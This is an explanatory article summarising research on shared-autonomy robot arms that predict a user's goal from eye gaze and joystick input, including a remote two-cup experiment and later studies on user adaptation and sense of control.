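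Few robots had acted on natural gaze before, and the results were mixed. Aronson and Admoni describe a serving robot that performed better when it tracked people's gaze as they chose from a menu and started moving before they had finished choosing. In another experiment, people used a robotic pointer to place tiles on a screen. They did better when the pointer used their gaze to help them than when it used their gaze to hinder them, but no better than when it did neither.

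### When an early prediction helps

The paper's main example is a robot on a flat surface with two possible goals ahead of it, one above the other. At point A, where the robot starts, it can only make progress toward either goal by moving right. The user's push to the right doesn't reveal which goal they want, but the robot doesn't need that information yet. At point C, much closer to the goals, the robot has to move up for one and down for the other, so it now needs the information, and the user's push up or down provides it.

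Point B lies between them. From there, the best route is up and to the right for one goal and down and to the right for the other. If the user keeps pushing right, the robot can't tell which route to take. An early prediction helps only in places like this, where the best motion depends on the goal but the robot can't infer the goal from the user's command.

Aronson and Admoni proved that such places matter little if users can steer freely and steer well. The proof concerns regret, which is the value lost when the robot takes some action other than the best one. Let R be the smallest loss from any other action, measured on the same scale as the Q scores, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. If people choose commands as the shared autonomy model assumes, the probability that the user gives anything but the best command is at most

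(|A| − 1)e^(−R) ÷ (1 + (|A| − 1)e^(−R))

With five actions, this probability is about 17 percent when R is 3 and 1 percent when R is 6. Once R is large enough, the robot takes the best action whenever the user commands it, so it can make a mistake only when the user does. Multiplying this probability by the largest possible loss therefore gives an upper limit on the expected regret. If the worst mistake loses twice as many points as the mildest, the limit is about 1 point when R is 3 and 0.12 when R is 6. The expected regret goes to zero as mistakes become more serious, provided that the largest loss grows less than exponentially with R.

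This guarantee does not hold under modal control. The robot can move along all six axes at once, but the user can command only two at a time, so the best command may not be available. The proof treats a push straight to the right at point B as an unlikely mistake, but if the joystick can't command a diagonal, that push is the best the user can do. Even a user who makes no mistakes then gives the robot too little information to help fully.

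Aronson's thesis extends the argument to robots that no one controls with a joystick. Someone making a hot drink sensibly starts by heating water, whether they want tea or coffee. A robot watching them can fetch a mug, which both drinks need, but has to wait for a later step before it can fetch anything else.

### Combining gaze and joystick

The new system used a modified version of the lab's sequence model. A single model, trained on HARMONIC, replaced the separate models for each marshmallow, and it treated every look at a candidate object as a look at either "my goal" or "other goal". The software ran the model once for each cup, treating that cup as the goal, and compared the results. The system could therefore use recordings with three marshmallows to predict a choice between two cups. The paper calls the new model's results on the old marshmallow trials comparable to the original's,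 but the new model's accuracy of 57.8 percent was lower and only matched that of counting looks.

To merge the two sources, the robot multiplied their probabilities:

p(g | gaze, joystick) = p(g | gaze) × p(g | joystick) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the goals)

This assumes that the two cups are equally likely at the start and that gaze and joystick are independent once the goal is fixed. As with the marshmallows, a confident but wrong gaze prediction can outweigh a correct joystick prediction. If the gaze prediction assigns the wrong cup a probability of 95 percent and the joystick prediction assigns the right cup 80 percent, the combined probability of the right cup is about 17 percent. The joystick prediction would have to pass 95 percent before the robot favored the right cup.

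### Driving the lab's robot from home

Because of the pandemic, all 12 people took part from home. Each received a laptop, a joystick, a webcam and a screen-based eye tracker, set them up, and drove the lab's robot arm while watching it on live video. The researchers recruited participants through university notices and word of mouth. All were under 41, and eight had at least some experience operating robots.

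Aronson and Admoni designed the task to recreate point B. Two cups stood in front of the arm, and the gripper started midway between them. In earlier experiments, people had usually begun by moving the arm forward and tilting the gripper to face the right way, which both cups required. The sideways movement depended on which cup the user wanted, and so did the gripper's roll, because the handles pointed in different directions. A robot that identified the cup early could start both of these movements while the user was doing something else.

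Each participant practiced for about five minutes and did four trials without assistance. They then did four trials with each of three kinds of prediction, based on the joystick alone, gaze alone, or the two merged. The researchers balanced the order across participants.

Participants mostly did not use their eyes to give the robot commands, even though it now responded to gaze. When the researchers asked afterward in which trials the robot had responded to gaze, eight participants had noticed none, two wrongly chose the joystick trials, and only one identified both gaze conditions. Several had forgotten about the eye tracker or thought it was only recording.

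### Faster trials, but no overall gain

The joystick-based probability for the right cup rose gradually during a trial. The gaze-based prediction typically stayed near 50 percent until the participant first looked at one of the cups, and then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

Aronson and Admoni called a gaze prediction early if it stayed at least 10 percentage points away from 50 percent from 20 seconds into the trial until the end. They chose 20 seconds because the robot had usually finished the movements common to both cups by then. Of the 47 merged trials, 21 had an early prediction, nine had a late one and 17 had none. They describe the 21 early predictions as accurate, but a prediction could meet their criterion while favoring the wrong cup.

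The early-gaze trials were shorter than the joystick-only trials, and participants used the joystick for a smaller share of the time. The paper gives the difference in trial length in logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, the joystick-only trials lasted longer by somewhere between 8 and 82 percent, a wide 95 percent confidence interval. The robot's movements fit the argument about point B. The robot helped with the forward movement equally in every group, but before the 20-second mark it helped with the sideways movement only in the early-gaze trials.

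Taken together, though, the merged trials were not significantly shorter than the joystick-only trials, they did not require significantly less joystick use, and participants did not rate them higher. Comparing all the trials is fairer because every participant used both systems in a balanced order. The researchers picked out the early-gaze trials afterward, based on what participants had done, and these trials may have been easier. Someone who looks at a cup in the first 20 seconds may already have the gripper under control, while someone struggling to tilt it may not look at a cup until much later. Sorting the joystick-only trials the same way, by when the participant first looked at a cup, would have made a better comparison.

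The statistical test also treated every trial as a separate observation, although each participant contributed several. So a few quick participants who tended to look at the cups early could account for much of the difference.

Aronson and Admoni offer two explanations for the lack of an overall gain. Early predictions may have been too rare or helped too little to change the average, and bad gaze predictions in other trials may have canceled out the benefit. Both are plausible, but with 12 participants the experiment can't distinguish them from the possibility that gaze saved no time.

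### When gaze was wrong or missing

Gaze-only trials took longer than trials in either of the other two conditions, and between 13 and 80 percent longer than joystick-only trials if the logarithms are interpreted in the same way as before.

One reason is that in 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze, alone or merged, the software found no goal-directed fixation, so gaze provided no information. As in the eating task, participants may have managed without looking directly at their goal, or they may have been busy rotating the gripper. When this happened with gaze alone, the robot helped with the movements common to both cups and then left the user to finish without assistance.

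Wrong predictions were worse. If a participant glanced at the left cup while heading for the right one, or the tracker misplaced a glance, the robot set off for the left cup. To steer away without hitting it, the participant had to watch the gripper and the left cup, and each further look at that cup strengthened the wrong prediction. Pushing the joystick fully toward the right cup did not change the prediction, because the robot did not use the joystick to predict the goal. Participants found a wrong prediction almost impossible to correct. One compared the experience to holding on to "a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot was heading for.

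On a seven-point scale, participants felt less in control with gaze alone than with the joystick alone, and agreed less that the robot did what they wanted or perceived their goals accurately. They also rated gaze alone lower than the merged system on accuracy and on whether they would like to use it. Ratings for the merged system and the joystick alone did not differ significantly on any of the five questions.

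Aronson and Admoni proposed, but did not test, using gaze only for the initial prediction and ignoring it once the joystick starts to distinguish between the goals. This would break the loop, because a firm push toward the correct cup would then override any number of looks at the wrong one. The robot could still start toward the wrong cup, and with modal control the user might have to change modes before pushing it back.

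In his thesis, Aronson suggested a bolder approach, in which a robot with no information picks a goal at random and relies on the user to object if it is wrong. If it guesses right, the user may not have to steer at all. A single push of the joystick, a confused glance or a spoken word could show that the guess was wrong. The gaze-only trials show that this approach depends heavily on corrections being easy to make.

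### Applying the results to wheelchair users

Participants watched the robot through one fixed camera, unlike someone with a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. This made depth hard to judge, which participants named as their main difficulty, and it may have changed where they looked. It also made eye tracking much easier, because the software didn't have to account for head movements or work out where a gaze fell in three-dimensional space.

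In the thesis, Aronson discusses several limits besides possible differences in disabled users' gaze. The robot has to know in advance every object the user might want, where it is, and how to pick it up, which is difficult in a kitchen. At home, people also look at obstacles and at whoever they are talking to. Aronson expects better software to make gaze more useful, but thinks the timing of gaze is inherently unreliable, even with a perfect eye tracker.

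Practice could also change how much gaze adds. Aronson noticed that participants in the cup experiment steered differently when the robot was helping, which violates an assumption of the shared autonomy model. They began pushing toward their chosen cup before they needed to, apparently to show the robot what they wanted, and they did this more as they gained experience. A person who has learned to do this spends less time at point B, so gaze adds less. Aronson concedes that a joystick used this way is an awkward way to select a goal, and that its advantage over a touchscreen or speech becomes less clear.

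Aronson continued this work at Tufts University with Elaine Schaertl Short. In their 2024 paper, *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles on a screen. Ten said they aimed in a general direction when they had assistance, and three said they did so without it. With assistance, people's key presses also changed direction less. These people adapted by giving vaguer commands, while those in the cup experiment gave clearer ones, so a designer can't assume that practice will always make joystick commands more informative.

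In the same paper, 30 people at a university used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of candy. The robot's list of goals contained three points around the cups but neither cup, so its assistance pulled the arm toward the wrong places. When the user and the robot each contributed half of the motion, participants succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The 16 who had done worst then moved to an easier setting, in which the arm was slower and the user contributed 80 percent of the motion, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Everyone picked up a cup at least once. Some first moved the arm around to learn how it responded, and others looked for a position above the cup where the arm would stay still.

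Aronson and Short conclude that people can learn to work around a robot that assists toward the wrong goal. But no participant did the task without the misleading help, so the study can't show how much that help hindered them. Participants could also override the robot directly with the joystick, and many had watched others before taking their turn.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyzed the assistance mathematically, without assuming anything about how users behave. They identified runaway confidence in a goal as a problem, proposed a correction, and found that assistance restricts what users can make the robot do. Bayes' rule illustrates how such confidence can build up. In the two-cup example from the first section, a user who had pushed left ten times would need ten equally clear pushes to the right to bring the odds back to even.

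Admoni's HARP Lab at Carnegie Mellon also continued to study gaze in driving, the subject of a 2024 doctoral thesis by Abhijat Biswas recorded in the lab's *news archive*. For assistive arms, the lab turned to how much help people want. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide an arm to an object with a joystick while the robot's share of the control varied from none to all. The robot was given the target object in advance, so it never helped toward the wrong one. Participants still felt less in control of the arm as the robot's share grew, though the arm took shorter paths. Even perfect goal prediction would therefore leave a choice between efficiency and the user's sense of control.

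Participants then did eight trials with a dial that set the robot's share of control, starting at 50 percent. In two-thirds of the trials they never turned the dial during the task, and in just over half the average setting stayed at or near 50 percent. This may reflect the starting position, or the effort of using a dial while steering, as much as a real preference. Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience control differently, and plan to adapt the study for people with limited upper-body mobility.
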